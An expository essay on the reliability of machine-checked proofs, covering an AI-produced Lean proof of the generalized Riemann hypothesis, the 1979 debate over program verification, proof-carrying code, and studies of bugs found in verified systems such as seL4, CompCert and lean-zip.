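DeMillo and Lipton expect little benefit from learning that a conjecture is true. Many theorems have the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then …", and they say nobody goes through the literature deleting the "if". But people who use such a theorem care whether its condition holds. In 1976, for example, Gary Miller showed that if the generalized Riemann hypothesis is true, the numbers tried in the Miller–Rabin test need not be chosen at random. Eric Bach later showed that, under the same hypothesis, trying the numbers up to 2(ln p)² is enough to be certain whether p is prime, which means fewer than 9,600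 numbers for a 30-digit p. Before November, passing the test for all of these numbers proved p prime only if the hypothesis was true. Now it proves p prime unconditionally, and people can use this result without understanding Alpöge's argument.

This gain is small, since other methods already prove such numbers prime. Aaronson also points out that OpenAI's weaker theorem from October, with 7/8 in place of 1/2, already had most of the consequences for number theory that the full hypothesis would have. DeMillo and Lipton could fairly reply that mathematicians wanted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis mainly for the ideas it would bring.

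### An explanation

On 20 November the release contained almost no explanation, so Ellenberg's reaction is easy to understand. It did not include a reason why the bound in the first step should hold, and even Alpöge could not have explained it fully.

How much a proof explains can change, though, while the proof stays the same. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) lists three results announced that day in order of how "digested" they were. Alpöge and two colleagues had written a human-readable proof that solutions to the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, can break down in finite time. For a similar result about the Navier–Stokes equations, Alpöge and one of those colleagues had a paper whose strategy was broadly clear but which still needed proper writing. The proof of the generalized Riemann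 hypothesis existed only in Lean. AI played a large part in all three results, and all had Lean code, so the last proof was unreadable because nobody had yet explained it, not because of AI or formalization.

Rubinstein's guide starts that work, but much remains to be done, since the thirteen hypotheses are still unproved. The compact edition may help people who write explanations by giving them less code to search, but a short formal proof can be as hard to understand as a long one.

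DeMillo and Lipton propose that AI companies pick one theorem, submit an abstract to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society and send someone who can explain the result and answer questions from the floor. This is a good test of whether anyone understands a proof, though a poor talk would not make the theorem any less certain. Alpöge has said that he intends to learn the argument well enough to speak about it.

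Mathematicians can also accept a proof that explains little. Appel and Haken's 1,936 configurations give little insight into why four colours are enough, yet textbooks call the result a theorem. Weatherall and Wolfson, in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, argue that a proof need not be formally correct to have value as a source of knowledge, and that correctness alone does not give it such value. Kempe's faulty proof supports the first claim, since Heawood and later Appel and Haken built on it. Alpöge's release is harder to reconcile with the second, because it was correct and unread, and people still learned from it something they had wanted to know since 1859.

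### Methods to reuse

DeMillo and Lipton say that a proof's usefulness is "effectively zero" if a graduate student cannot extract a new way of thinking from it. This is true of an unread proof as a source of ideas, because a number theorist with a related problem can't adapt an argument nobody has explained.

However, formal proofs allow another kind of reuse. Most of Alpöge's code builds general tools, and someone writing another Lean proof can cite a theorem from it without knowing how that theorem's proof works. The kernel has checked the proof, but the person citing the theorem has to check the definitions in its statement. Someone reading only the statement of the Riemann hypothesis could skip those definitions, because Mathlib's version doesn't use them.

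A proof that no one has understood may also do harm. Tao (2026) warned in September, before either of the Navier–Stokes results, that a mainly AI-generated solution could contaminate the problem "as a source of further advances". Engineers do not need an answer to predict the weather, so much of the problem's value was in the mathematics people would develop while trying to solve it. An answer alone removes part of the reason to try without supplying that mathematics.

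Thurston described a similar case that involved no machine. As a young man he proved major theorems about foliations (ways of slicing a space into layers) and published them in papers that only readers with the right background could follow. Other mathematicians began advising students to stay out of the subject because they thought he would soon leave little to prove, though he thought plenty of interesting questions remained. In his later work he put more effort into giving people the background they needed to join in.

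It is too early to say whether number theorists will lose interest in the Riemann hypothesis. In the first week, at least, people worked hard to map, explain and shorten the proof.

### When simpler proofs follow quickly

On 26 October 2026, less than a month before Alpöge's release, OpenAI had published a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, also with a Lean proof. The hypothesis is about a puzzle called 3-SAT. You have n statements, each true or false, and a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". You have to find out whether some choice of true and false satisfies every condition. Trying all the choices takes 2ⁿ attempts. Faster methods were known, but under the hypothesis, any method's worst-case time must grow at least as fast as cⁿ, for some fixed number c above 1. The refutation shows that a method can beat every such rate once n is large enough.

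Lance Fortnow (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, reports that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic also released its own refutation, whose core algorithm Claude had found on 16 October without human input. So someone who wants to check that the hypothesis is false no longer has to start from OpenAI's proof. How hard a theorem is to check depends on the easiest proof available, and here that difficulty fell within a week.

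The refutation also had an effect that didn't depend on anyone understanding it. Researchers had assumed the hypothesis, or a stronger version of it, to show that many other problems are hard. Those results lost their support as soon as people knew that the hypothesis was false, even if they didn't know why.

People probably found simpler proofs so quickly because a refutation of this kind consists of an algorithm and an argument that it is correct and fast. Once experts know that such an algorithm exists and roughly how it works, they can look for a simpler one. Alpöge's argument combines several theories, and few people know all of them. Sernau's rewriting shortened the argument within five days, but the explanation is taking longer.

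Mathematicians have waited much longer for a second proof. In 1896 they first proved the prime number theorem, which gives the approximate number of primes up to n. About half a century later, Atle Selberg and Paul Erdős found a proof that is called elementary because it avoids complex analysis, though it isn't easier to follow.

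## Can a program be proved correct in the way a theorem is?

Long before Lean accepted an unread proof of the Riemann hypothesis, computer scientists were arguing about unread proofs that programs do what they should. Some critics said nobody would have good reason to believe such proofs. Others said no proof could establish how a real machine will behave.

### What a proof about a program shows

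Proving a program correct requires a specification, a formal statement of what the program should do. The theorem is that the program meets the specification for every permitted input. McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, credits Alan Turing and John von Neumann with the first such proofs, for small programs. Robert Floyd described their method in general form in 1967.

Take a function that should return the larger of two whole numbers, a and b:

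`if a ≥ b then return a, else return b`

A first attempt at a specification might be that the result is at least as large as both a and b. The proof has two cases. If a ≥ b, the function returns a, which meets the specification. Otherwise b is greater than a, and the function returns b, which also meets it. The proof covers every pair of whole numbers, while tests could cover only some of them.

Unfortunately, this function meets the same specification:

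`return |a| + |b|`

|a| means a without its sign, so |−3| is 3. Given 3 and 5, the function returns 8, which is at least as large as both numbers but is the wrong answer. The proof is still sound, because |a| is never less than a, and adding |b|, which is never negative, can't make the result smaller. The same reasoning works for b. A proof assistant would accept the proof, because the theorem is true.

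The specification lacks a clause saying that the result must equal a or b. Adding it rules out the wrong function, since 8 is neither 3 nor 5, and leaves only one possible result for each pair of inputs. Checking the proof again would never have exposed the gap. Someone had to read the specification and think of a bad program that satisfied it, which is Pollack's question "What theorem is it?" applied to software. Even the corrected specification doesn't limit how long the function may take or forbid it to delete a file.

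### The attack of 1979

The best-known attack on proofs of program correctness is *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979). De Millo and Lipton returned to the theme in 2026, when they criticized OpenAI's Lean proofs.

*Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* begins with mathematics, and argues that writing down a proof does little by itself to make people believe a theorem, and that belief comes from what mathematicians do next. According to the 1977 conference version, they read, referee and discuss the proof, put it into their own words, generalize it, use the theorem and connect it with other theorems. Carl Friedrich Gauss found at least half a dozen proofs of the law of quadratic reciprocity, a theorem about the remainders of square numbers, and by 1979 there were more than fifty.

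Proofs full of calculation get less of this treatment. De Millo and his co-authors describe two groups of topologists, one American and one Japanese, who announced contradictory results and exchanged proofs. Neither group could find a mistake in the other's work. A third group then obtained the American result by another method, and the Japanese group reconsidered. According to the conference version of their paper, one of the Americans was so unsettled that he gave up mathematics.

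De Millo and colleagues thought proofs about programs would fare much worse, because they are long without being deep. They imagined a programmer who gives a 300-line program to an automatic verifier and comes back hours later to find a 20,000-line proof and the message "VERIFIED". Nobody would read the proof, tell a friend about it or use its ideas elsewhere, so the programmer could only believe the message blindly.

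They also doubted that anyone could say precisely what a real program should do. The French national railway's payroll needed more than 3,000 pay rates, including one for going uphill and another for going downhill. A specification for such a system may be about as long as the program. People must translate what they want into formal language, and no formal proof can cover that step. Comparing a program with its specification is also a useful check only if the two are independent. In practice, programmers revise each based on the other, so the same misunderstanding can end up in both.

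Real systems also change daily or even hourly, and altering one line can ruin a program. A determined researcher might spend two or three years verifying an important program that was going to stay the same. But De Millo and his co-authors saw no reason to think that a proof about one version would help with the next, or that proofs about the parts would combine into a proof about the whole.

Finally, they feared overconfidence. The designers of Euclid, a programming language for verified programs, had made no special provision for run-time errors, because verified programs should not have any. The critics compared this to the *Titanic*. They wanted programmers to aim for reliability, as engineers do, and predicted that no real program would ever get the message "VERIFIED".

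### The replies

Leslie Lamport answered in a letter to Communications of the ACM (*Comments on Social Processes and Proofs*, 1979) that a theorem either follows from the axioms or does not, and that nobody can settle this by "a general election". He compared programmers who only test their work to geometers before Euclid, who could only test a theorem on some diagrams. In his view, a program without an argument for its correctness has the status of a conjecture.

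In a note later added to *Letter to the Editor* (1979), Lamport explains that he was protesting against the same magazine's rules for publishing algorithms, which covered indentation and comments but didn't require any argument that the program worked. He hadn't meant to write a rebuttal of the 1979 paper, which he thought contained excellent observations. He did object that it contrasted a sensible engineering approach without verification with a view of verification held only by its most naive supporters, though he admitted there were quite a few of them.

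W. D. Maurer, who taught verification, went through the paper point by point in the same issue. To show that people do tell each other about such proofs, he described a short program that sorts 100 numbers. It compares two neighbouring numbers. If they are in the wrong order, it swaps them and steps back one place; otherwise it steps forward. A colleague could not prove that the program stops, because its position, I, moves both up and down the list.

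Maurer was a mile down the motorway when he saw the answer, and he drove back to explain it. Let U be the number of pairs, neighbours or not, that are in the wrong order, and consider

2U − I + 99

A step forward without a swap raises I by 1, so the total falls by 1. A swap followed by a step back lowers both U and I by 1, so the total again falls by 1. At the start of the list the program can't step back, so it swaps and moves forward, and the total falls by 3. The total is a whole number that is never negative while the program is running, so it can't fall forever, and the program must stop.

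De Millo and his co-authors replied that this supported their case, since Maurer could enjoy thinking about the program because it was short and elegant, and would hardly have turned the car round for report-writing code in an accounts package. They seem right about what people find interesting. But it matters less that nobody wants to read a proof if a reliable program can check it. Maurer pointed out that nobody reads the machine code a compiler produces either. People trust the compiler, and he hoped they would come to trust verifiers in the same way.

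Maurer's reply is stronger on changing programs. If a program consists of a main part and n subroutines, one can prove n + 1 separate theorems, and the proof about the main part uses only the specifications of the subroutines. Someone who rewrites one subroutine has to prove that the new version meets the old specification, but can keep the other proofs. This works only if the specification stays the same, and users often want the program to do something new.

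Richard Hill, who worked on statistical software and sided with the critics, cited a survey of 69 organizations in Communications of the ACM. The organizations spent 48% of their staff hours maintaining and enhancing programs. Of that time, 40% went to enhancements for users and only 17% to emergency fixes and routine debugging. A proof that a program met its old specification would not have helped with the enhancements.

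Maurer conceded the point about specifications. He distinguished a program that fails to meet its specification from a specification that fails to describe what people want, and said that only the first problem can be addressed by proof. A verified program might send out a cheque for $0.00 because its specification did not rule that out. Another reader, Joshua Turner, went further and argued that a formal specification is itself a program of about the same size, with the same kinds of mistakes.

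That is plausible for the railway payroll but not for sorting. The specification of a sorting program can be that the output is in order and contains the same items as the input, however the program does the sorting. Verification is most useful when it is much easier to say what a program should achieve than to write the program.

Thirty years later, Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009), in *Social processes, program verification and all that*, accepted that developing proofs and programs is a social process but denied that formal checking interferes with it. They would let computers certify theorems and leave people to explain them. They also reversed one of the 1979 arguments. Programs are long texts in a formal language, and most of them work most of the time, so people must have ways to manage such texts. Mathematicians could use the same methods for long formal proofs.

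Asperti and colleagues compare a good proof assistant to the type checker that programmers run as they write to catch certain mistakes early. Used this way, a proof assistant helps people revise and share their work. They warn against using it only to reject finished proofs, because mathematicians have also learned from wrong ones.

### Which predictions held

Asperti and his co-authors concluded that the gloomy predictions of 1979 had largely proved wrong. They pointed to a verified compiler for the programming language C and to verified parts of operating systems. Paulson (2025) reports in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* that people have since verified all the functions of seL4, the core of an operating system. The flat prediction that nobody would verify a system that does a real job was therefore wrong.

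Other parts of the paper have lasted better. Lipton, who co-wrote it, looks back on it with mixed feelings in *A Polemical Overreach?* (2019). That title comes from a dispute over whether the paper belonged in a collection of classics that the computer scientist Harry Lewis was editing. Lewis, who planned to include it, noted that verification was common for hardware designs but still rare for large software systems.

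| Prediction or claim in 1979 | How it has fared |
|---|---|
| Nobody will verify a system that does a real job | Wrong |
| People will not read the proofs | Right, but a program can check them |
| The step from what people want to a formal specification will stay informal | Right |
| A proof about one version will not help with the next | Too strong, since proofs about unchanged parts can carry over |
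| Verification will not become as central to software as proof is to mathematics | Still right in 2019, judging by Lewis's remark |

Lipton doesn't withdraw the argument. He still wants proofs to explain, and he asks, "Who proves that the specification is correct?" But he also asks readers whether he and his co-authors had missed the point. They had partly missed it about explanation, because someone flying in a plane wants the software to work and doesn't need new ideas from the proof.

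### Fetzer and the physical machine

In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program verification* that the idea of proving programs correct rests on an ambiguity. An algorithm is an abstract method, so people can prove things about it as they do about numbers. A program in a computer's memory is part of a physical system, and people can find out what a physical system will do only from experience. Fetzer concluded that no proof can guarantee how a program will perform.

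Ten verification researchers protested in *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter published with Fetzer's reply in the March 1989 Communications of the ACM. They called his article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and said he was attacking a position that nobody held. Fetzer answered that he was attacking C. A. R. Hoare, a founder of the field, who had written that one can, in principle, work out all the consequences of executing a program from its text by deduction alone. That is too strong as a claim about physical machines, because one cannot tell from a program's text whether a memory chip is about to fail.

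The logician Barwise, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, thought both sides were circling an old puzzle about how mathematics can apply to the world at all. His answer is that a theorem about a program is a theorem about a mathematical model of the computer. What people learn about the real computer has the form:

If the machine behaves as the model describes, then the program meets its specification.

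A proof can establish this whole sentence, but only experience can support the part after "if". Engineers are in the same position when they use mathematics to design a bridge. Barwise considers models of computers better than most models, since people built the machines and know how they work. But he warns against confusing a model with the thing it represents, which he calls the Fallacy of Identification and sees in some writing on verification.

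The faulty function |a| + |b| shows how much can depend on the model. Its result is at least as large as both inputs if the numbers can be any size. But many programs store whole numbers in 32 bits, where the largest is 2,147,483,647, and on many machines a sum above that wraps round to the negative numbers. If a and b are both 2,000,000,000, the function returns −294,967,296. The theorem is still true for whole numbers of any size, but it doesn't apply to this machine.

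The remedy is to put 32-bit arithmetic into the model, and then the proof fails. Maurer had already said in 1979 that a proof that ignores word size is incomplete without a second proof about the program on its actual machine. The model can be extended down to the circuits. Barwise quotes critics of Fetzer who argued that the remaining gap, between a physical logic gate and its mathematical description, is too small to matter much. But no model includes everything, and somebody has to deal with overheating and faulty chips by other means.

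Paulson thinks Fetzer's argument works only against people who believe that verification makes testing unnecessary. He asked a colleague, Gerwin Klein, what was left to test in seL4. Klein's list includes code the proof assumes to be correct, configurations the proof does not cover, speed, and how the system works with other software. Klein's team also tests verified code to confirm that the functions it offers to other programs are the ones they intended, which checks the specification.

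Testing can't replace the proof either, because each test tries one case, while a proof covers all the cases in the model. After a short drive, a driver can predict how a car will handle a steep hill. Computer systems are less predictable, and Paulson compares one to a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it. De Millo and his co-authors had used the same fact, that tiny changes can have huge effects, as an argument against verification, but it is a better argument against relying on tests alone.

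Part of Fetzer's objection still holds. The four colour theorem is about maps, and it stays true even if the computer that checked it breaks down. With a verified program, people usually care about what the machine does, so the hardware matters every time the program runs.

### Proof-carrying code

Most users can't verify the software they run, and the people who could may have reasons to lie about it. In the 1990s, George Necula and Peter Lee proposed a way around this called proof-carrying code. An untrusted supplier sends a program with a formal proof that it is safe to run. The user's computer verifies the proof with a small checker and runs the program only if the proof passes.

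Appel and colleagues built their 803-line checker for this purpose. It checks the theorem that a program in the Sparc processor's machine language never executes an illegal instruction and never reads or writes memory outside a permitted range.

To state this formally, they describe the state of the processor as a pair (r, m), where r gives the number in each register (a small store inside the processor) and m gives the number at each memory address. Every legal instruction has a rule that leads from one state to the next. For example, the rule for adding registers 2 and 3 and putting the sum in register 1 is, in simplified form,

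r′(1) = r(2) + r(3), with r′(x) = r(x) for every other register x, and m′ = m

No rule covers an illegal instruction, and the rule for reading memory applies only to permitted addresses. A program that breaks the policy therefore reaches a state with no next state. "Safe" can then mean that the program never reaches such a state, wherever in memory the user loads it.

Suppose a program adds up 100 numbers in a loop. The supplier has to prove that the loop never reads a 101st, for instance by showing that its counter is between 0 and 99 at every read. Such facts can be hard to find for a large program, and no proof-finding program can succeed for every safe program. The supplier can find them more easily than the user, because the supplier's compiler can record why each step is safe and write the proof as it compiles the program, leaving the checker only to confirm the proof's steps.

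If the supplier can't find a proof, the program doesn't run, even if it is safe. The supplier can't substitute an easier theorem, because the user's checker supplies the definition of safety. The theorem contains the program's instructions, written as numbers, so anyone who tampers with the program in transit needs a new proof. The model of the processor doesn't have to describe every instruction. It treats missing ones as illegal, which inconveniences the supplier but doesn't endanger the user.

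The user still has to trust the checker and the definitions behind the theorem, but these are far shorter than the systems for running downloaded Java programs, which required users to trust between 50,000 and 200,000 lines of code. Only 105 lines of the definitions define safety, while 1,465 describe the Sparc processor. Fetzer's objection here is about whether those 1,465 lines match the real chip.

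Proof-carrying code avoids most of the difficulties that De Millo and his co-authors described. Nobody has to read the proofs, one short specification serves every program, and a supplier who changes a program can have the compiler produce a new proof. This is possible because the theorem is so weak. A program meant to return the larger of two numbers could return |a| + |b| instead and still pass, as long as it kept to its own part of the memory.

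## How well has proved software held up in use?

Some teams have proved that a whole program does what its specification requires, which is much harder than proof-carrying code. Researchers have since tested several such programs with automatic tools and found faults, mostly in parts the proofs did not cover.

### seL4

seL4 is an operating-system kernel, the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware. (It has nothing to do with the kernel of a proof assistant.) A fault in it can damage anything else on the machine. Its designers kept it small by leaving device drivers and most other services to ordinary programs.

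Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (*seL4*, 2009) used Isabelle to prove that seL4's C code does only what an abstract specification allows. They first proved that a detailed design matches the abstract specification, then that the C code matches the design. It follows that, if the proof's assumptions hold, seL4 never crashes or gets stuck in an endless loop, whatever the programs running on it do.

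| Part of the project in 2009 | Size or effort |
|---|---|
| C code | 8,700 lines, of which the proof covers about 7,500 |
| Assembly code | 600 lines, not covered |
| Isabelle proofs | 200,000 lines |
| Designing and writing seL4 | 2.2 person-years |
| Proving it correct | about 20 person-years |

The figure of 7,500 lines comes from Trustworthy Systems, the group behind the project. About nine of the 20 person-years went into general tools and libraries, and the team expected a similar proof for another operating-system kernel to take six person-years.

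Before the team began verifying the C code in earnest, student projects and work on a version for another processor had exposed 16 defects. The proof exposed another 144. Most were slips such as typos, but many of them could have crashed the system or made it insecure. For example, one type of processor signals "no interrupt" with the value 0xFF (255), and in one place the code checked for 0 instead. The comparison is a little unfair to testing, since the first 16 defects were found through ordinary use, not a determined search. Because the team fixed all these defects during development, the counts don't show how often the finished system fails.

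De Millo and his co-authors predicted in 1979 that a proof about one version of a program would not help with the next. Klein, Andronick and colleagues had kept their proofs up to date for years when they published *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* in 2014. They found that the effort a change required depended on how much of the system it affected. One new system call took a day to design and write, and less than a week of proof work. Another change altered under 5% of the code but broke properties that much of the proof relied on. Repairing the proof took about a person-year, 17% of the original effort.

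By 2014 the proofs and specifications had grown to 480,000 lines. They now covered security, including a proof that programs can't change data without permission. The team had also proved that the compiled machine code matches the C code, so users of the covered versions no longer had to trust the compiler. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what users still take on trust:

- about 340 lines of assembly code for ARM processors, and 1,200 lines that start the system
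- the hardware, and the code that manages its caches
- devices that can write directly to memory, such as some network cards, which must not overwrite seL4 itself
- for the proof that secrets don't leak, the absence of leaks through timing and other channels that the model leaves out

The assumption about devices matters most to someone building a product. An ordinary driver can't break seL4's security, but a driver for a device that writes directly to memory can, so the builder has to verify that driver as well.

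### CompCert and random testing

CompCert is a C compiler whose developers proved that its main stages preserve a program's meaning. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues used a tool called Csmith to test CompCert and the compilers of ten other teams.

Csmith writes random C programs. It avoids constructs to which the C standard gives no definite meaning, so each program should produce the same result with every correct compiler. Yang and colleagues compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared their output. If one version's output differed from the rest, its compiler was probably wrong. This method would miss an error that the compilers shared, but they never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong output.

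"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes three years of testing that led to reports of more than 325 bugs, including 202 in LLVM and 79 in GCC. Every compiler tested had turned a valid program into wrong code without warning. For instance, a version of GCC that came with Ubuntu Linux compiled a comparison incorrectly, so that the program treated 1 as greater than 255.

CompCert had a few bugs too. Six were in a part its developers had not proved correct, the front end, which first reads the C code. One of these made the compiled code evaluate `-1 <= (1 && x)` as false, though it is always true because `1 && x` is either 0 or 1.

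Two other bugs came from the model of the PowerPC processor that CompCert's proof used. One kind of PowerPC instruction has 16 bits for a signed number, so the number must lie between −32,768 and 32,767. CompCert produced such an instruction with −44,432 in it, which the proof allowed because the model didn't include the limit. The assembler, the program that handles CompCert's output next, rejected the instruction, so no faulty program resulted.

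The researchers found no errors in the stage where CompCert rewrites code to run faster, although every other compiler they tested had errors there. In GCC, 49 of the 79 bugs were in this stage. CompCert's main developer responded to the reports by extending the proof to more of the front end. By early 2011 the researchers had spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert, and its development version was the only compiler in which Csmith could not find errors that produced wrong code.

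The Csmith results are strong evidence that CompCert's proof made a difference, because unproved compilers did the same job and faced the same kind of test. The raw bug counts exaggerate the contrast, since the researchers spent most of their effort on GCC and LLVM, whose developers fixed bugs quickly. Csmith could not generate floating-point numbers, text strings or functions that call themselves, so it didn't test how CompCert handles these.

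### Three distributed systems

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified research prototypes that keep copies of data on several computers. Such systems must keep the copies consistent even when computers crash or the network is unreliable. The researchers found 16 bugs by reading the code, testing it and looking for bugs they had seen in similar systems.

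| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once |
| Verification tools | 3 | An interruption could make IronFleet's tools accept an incorrect program |
| Unproved code around the proved part | 11 | A Verdi server crashed if a request arrived in pieces |
| Proved protocols | 0 | |

Some of the bugs were serious. A user could hide a second command inside the name of a Verdi record, and the server would then give wrong answers to later requests. Chapar's proof assumed that the network delivers every message once, but its unproved code sent messages by a method that can lose or repeat them. A repeated message could overwrite new data with old. Chapar's theorem was still true, but the running system did not meet its conditions.

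The researchers spent more than eight months on the study and searched specifically for errors in the protocols, the rules the computers use to coordinate. They had found many such errors when they reviewed known bugs in unproved distributed systems, even mature ones. The bugs in the verified systems were mostly in a few hundred lines of code where proved and unproved parts meet. However, the researchers left out bugs in the operating system, the hardware and the core of the verifier, so the study isn't evidence that those parts were free of faults.

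### A compression library proved correct in Lean

*Formally verifying zlib* (Cuoq, 2012) discusses a wish of John Regehr, one of the researchers behind Csmith, for a version of the compression program gzip that was proved correct and also "respectably fast". In 2026, a library called lean-zip met at least the first of these requirements. According to *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026), Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, built it between February and April in about 660 sessions with Anthropic's Claude Code. One of its main theorems is that any data smaller than one gigabyte comes back unchanged after the library compresses and decompresses it.

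Kiran Gopinathan, who later isolated the bug behind the false Collatz disproof, tested the library in April and reported the results in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, published in To Proof Maintenance & Beyond! He removed the theorems and documentation to hide the existence of any proofs from the AI agent doing the testing. The agent, a version of Claude, then ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours. A fuzzer is a program that feeds another program huge numbers of odd inputs to make it fail. After 105,823,818 runs, the agent had found two bugs.

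The more serious one was in Lean's runtime, which every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes of memory. It calculates this total with 64-bit numbers, which start again from 0 after 2⁶⁴ − 1. If a file claims to contain 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the total wraps round to

24 + (2⁶⁴ − 1) − 2⁶⁴ = 23

The runtime then reserves 23 bytes and lets the program read far more data into them, overwriting whatever is stored next to them. A 156-byte ZIP file was enough to trigger this. Every version of Lean 4 up to that time had the bug.

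The other bug was in lean-zip's own code for opening ZIP archives, a part of the library that nobody had proved anything about. The code accepted a file's stated size without checking it. Another 156-byte file, whose contents were listed as several exabytes (billions of gigabytes), made the program run out of memory and crash.

The agent found no memory errors in the library's own code, which Gopinathan considers the remarkable result. The proofs only partly explain it, because Lean is designed to prevent such errors in any program, even one with no theorems. The fuzzers mainly tested for crashes and memory errors, so they were a weaker test of whether the library always returns the right data. Regehr (2026) reports a similar experience from his own tests of CompCert, where the faults were also outside the proved part.

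### Finding the edge of a proof

In these tests of CompCert, the distributed systems and lean-zip, nobody found a fault that contradicted a theorem. This is partly to be expected, since a valid proof rules out such faults as long as its assumptions hold. But the tests also show that the proofs were reliable in practice. The remaining faults were often close to the proved code, where someone who knows what the proof covers can look for them.

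Suppliers don't always make clear what they have proved. Andronick, in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, warns that inappropriate claims about seL4 could have serious consequences in real systems. She wants people to understand exactly what the proofs establish, under which conditions, and what that means in practice. Someone deciding whether to buy or approve a verified program can start by asking which property its makers proved. "Verified" may mean that a program does everything in a detailed specification, as with seL4, or only that it never uses memory it shouldn't. lean-zip's main theorem, taken alone, would also be true of a library that returned all data unchanged without compressing it. The project has other theorems, including some about the file format, and a buyer would need to read those too. The main theorem also applies only to data that lean-zip itself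 compressed, but an attacker would send a file made some other way.

The proof may cover a different version of the software from the one on sale. In 2009 the seL4 team reported that sending a message between programs took 224 processor cycles, close to the speed of the fastest comparable systems. They had measured this with optimized code that they had not yet verified, though they later spent about five person-months verifying it. In 2014 seL4 ran on both ARM and x86 processors, but the proof covered only the ARM versions.

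The buyer then needs to compare the proof's assumptions with the actual setting. Chapar's proof assumes a network that never loses or repeats messages, which is reasonable in a research paper but not for someone running Chapar on an ordinary network. A useful list of assumptions is specific enough for an engineer to check. For example, "no device except the processor writes to memory" is more useful than "the hardware works."

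The reliability of proved software also depends on its tools, including whatever turns the proved code into a running program. Lean (2026), the organization that develops the proof assistant, describes SampCert, a privacy library that Amazon uses to add carefully chosen random noise to data. SampCert's developers wrote their own translator from Lean to the code that runs, so users must trust that translator instead of Lean's compiler.

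A reviewer who has the answers to these questions can concentrate on testing the unproved parts. Fonseca and colleagues built tools to test these parts, and the tools could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

### Large solvers and small kernels

Isabelle, Rocq and Lean accept a proof only when a kernel has checked it. Dafny, the language used for IronFleet's proofs, relies on an SMT solver, a program that tries to decide automatically whether a logical formula is always true. For a function that returns the larger of a and b, the programmer writes the specification next to the code, and Dafny turns the two into formulas such as "if a ≥ b, then a is at least as large as both a and b". The solver can prove such simple formulas without the programmer writing any proof.

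Using a solver saves a great deal of work, but users have to trust the solver and the program that produces the formulas. Both are much larger than a kernel like HOL Light's. All three of the tool bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found were in IronFleet, the only one of the three systems to use Dafny. But those bugs were in the scripts and libraries around the solver, so they are not evidence that the solver gave a wrong answer.

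Solvers are also hard to predict. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) describes how easily a user can write something that keeps a solver running for hours, with no sign of whether it will finish. Experienced users learn to write their code in a way that suits the solver. Leonardo de Moura, who created the widely used solver Z3 before he started Lean, had a related problem at Microsoft, where small edits to a program could stop the solver from finding a proof it had found before. In either case the user has no proof, which is a nuisance but doesn't make an incorrect program look correct.

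seL4 uses both kinds of tool. Isabelle's kernel checks the proofs from the security properties down to the C code, but the comparison of C code with machine code also relies on Z3 and another solver. The seL4 team says openly that these solvers do not provide the same assurance as Isabelle. They accepted less assurance at this step because it allowed them to automate it.

A proof assistant can also use a solver's methods to search for a proof and then check the result with its kernel, as Lean's tactic `grind` does. In early results from Lean in June 2026, a Dafny-style verifier built in Lean was faster than Dafny on 24 of 27 test problems. It had previously been about three times slower. If other tests confirm this, speed will be a weaker reason to trust a large solver.

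### Programs and proofs written by AI

The seL4 team spent about nine times as long on proofs as on designing and writing the system. AI models have greatly reduced the work needed for some proofs. In July 2026, ImperialViolet reported an experiment with a Lean program that unpacks files in the Zstandard format. The program moves through a table of numbered states. To find the next state, it reads a few bits from the file and adds them to a starting number stored in the table. With 16 states, numbered 0 to 15, a state that reads two bits and adds them to 4 can lead only to states 4 to 7. If the starting number were 14, the sum could be 17, which isn't a valid state.

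Several AI models proved that this never happens for any table the program builds, along with three other properties of the tables. It took them about 20 minutes and a small part of a $20 monthly subscription. The human read the theorem and confirmed that the proof compiled and contained no unfinished steps. However, the models had to rewrite some of the program to make it easier to reason about. The result was also about ten times slower than the standard Zstandard program, and an attempt to replace slow parts with verified assembly code worked only for tiny functions.

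AI has also helped with larger proofs. According to Lean's June talk, Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore worked with Claude to verify the borrow checker of Move, a language for programs that run on blockchains. A borrow checker looks for unsafe uses of data. The work took 27 working days and produced 39,000 lines of Lean. Without AI it would have taken an estimated five to six months, though this is hard to check because nobody did the same work that way. Claude repaired proofs and handled routine cases, but Sergey still had to come up with new proof strategies, and one part of the argument took two days.

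Jason Hickey, a specialist in formal methods, directed AI agents to build everything from an application to a chip design. In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, Hickey (2026) reports that the work took five weeks of evenings and weekends, with ordinary consumer subscriptions. The agents wrote a compiler, a small system for running several tasks at once, and a processor. No person read any of the proofs or wrote any of the circuit code.

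Hickey spent his time on what the system should do. He first described each goal in ordinary language and had the agents look for gaps and contradictions. For each part, the agents then had to deliver a program, a specification, a proof, tests and a "certificate", which is a simpler version of the specification for a person to read. Lean's kernel checks that the full specification implies the certificate, so the certificate can't include anything the agents didn't prove. But it may leave something out, and a person still has to judge whether it describes the right thing.

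Different tools check different steps on the way from the specification to the chip:

| Step | How it is checked |
|---|---|
| From the specification to the circuit parts generated in Lean | Lean's kernel |
| From those parts to Verilog, the language that the chip-making tools read | SAT solver |
| Turning Verilog into logic gates | A test circuit that compares two designs on the same inputs |
| Comparing the finished network of gates with the Verilog | SAT solver |

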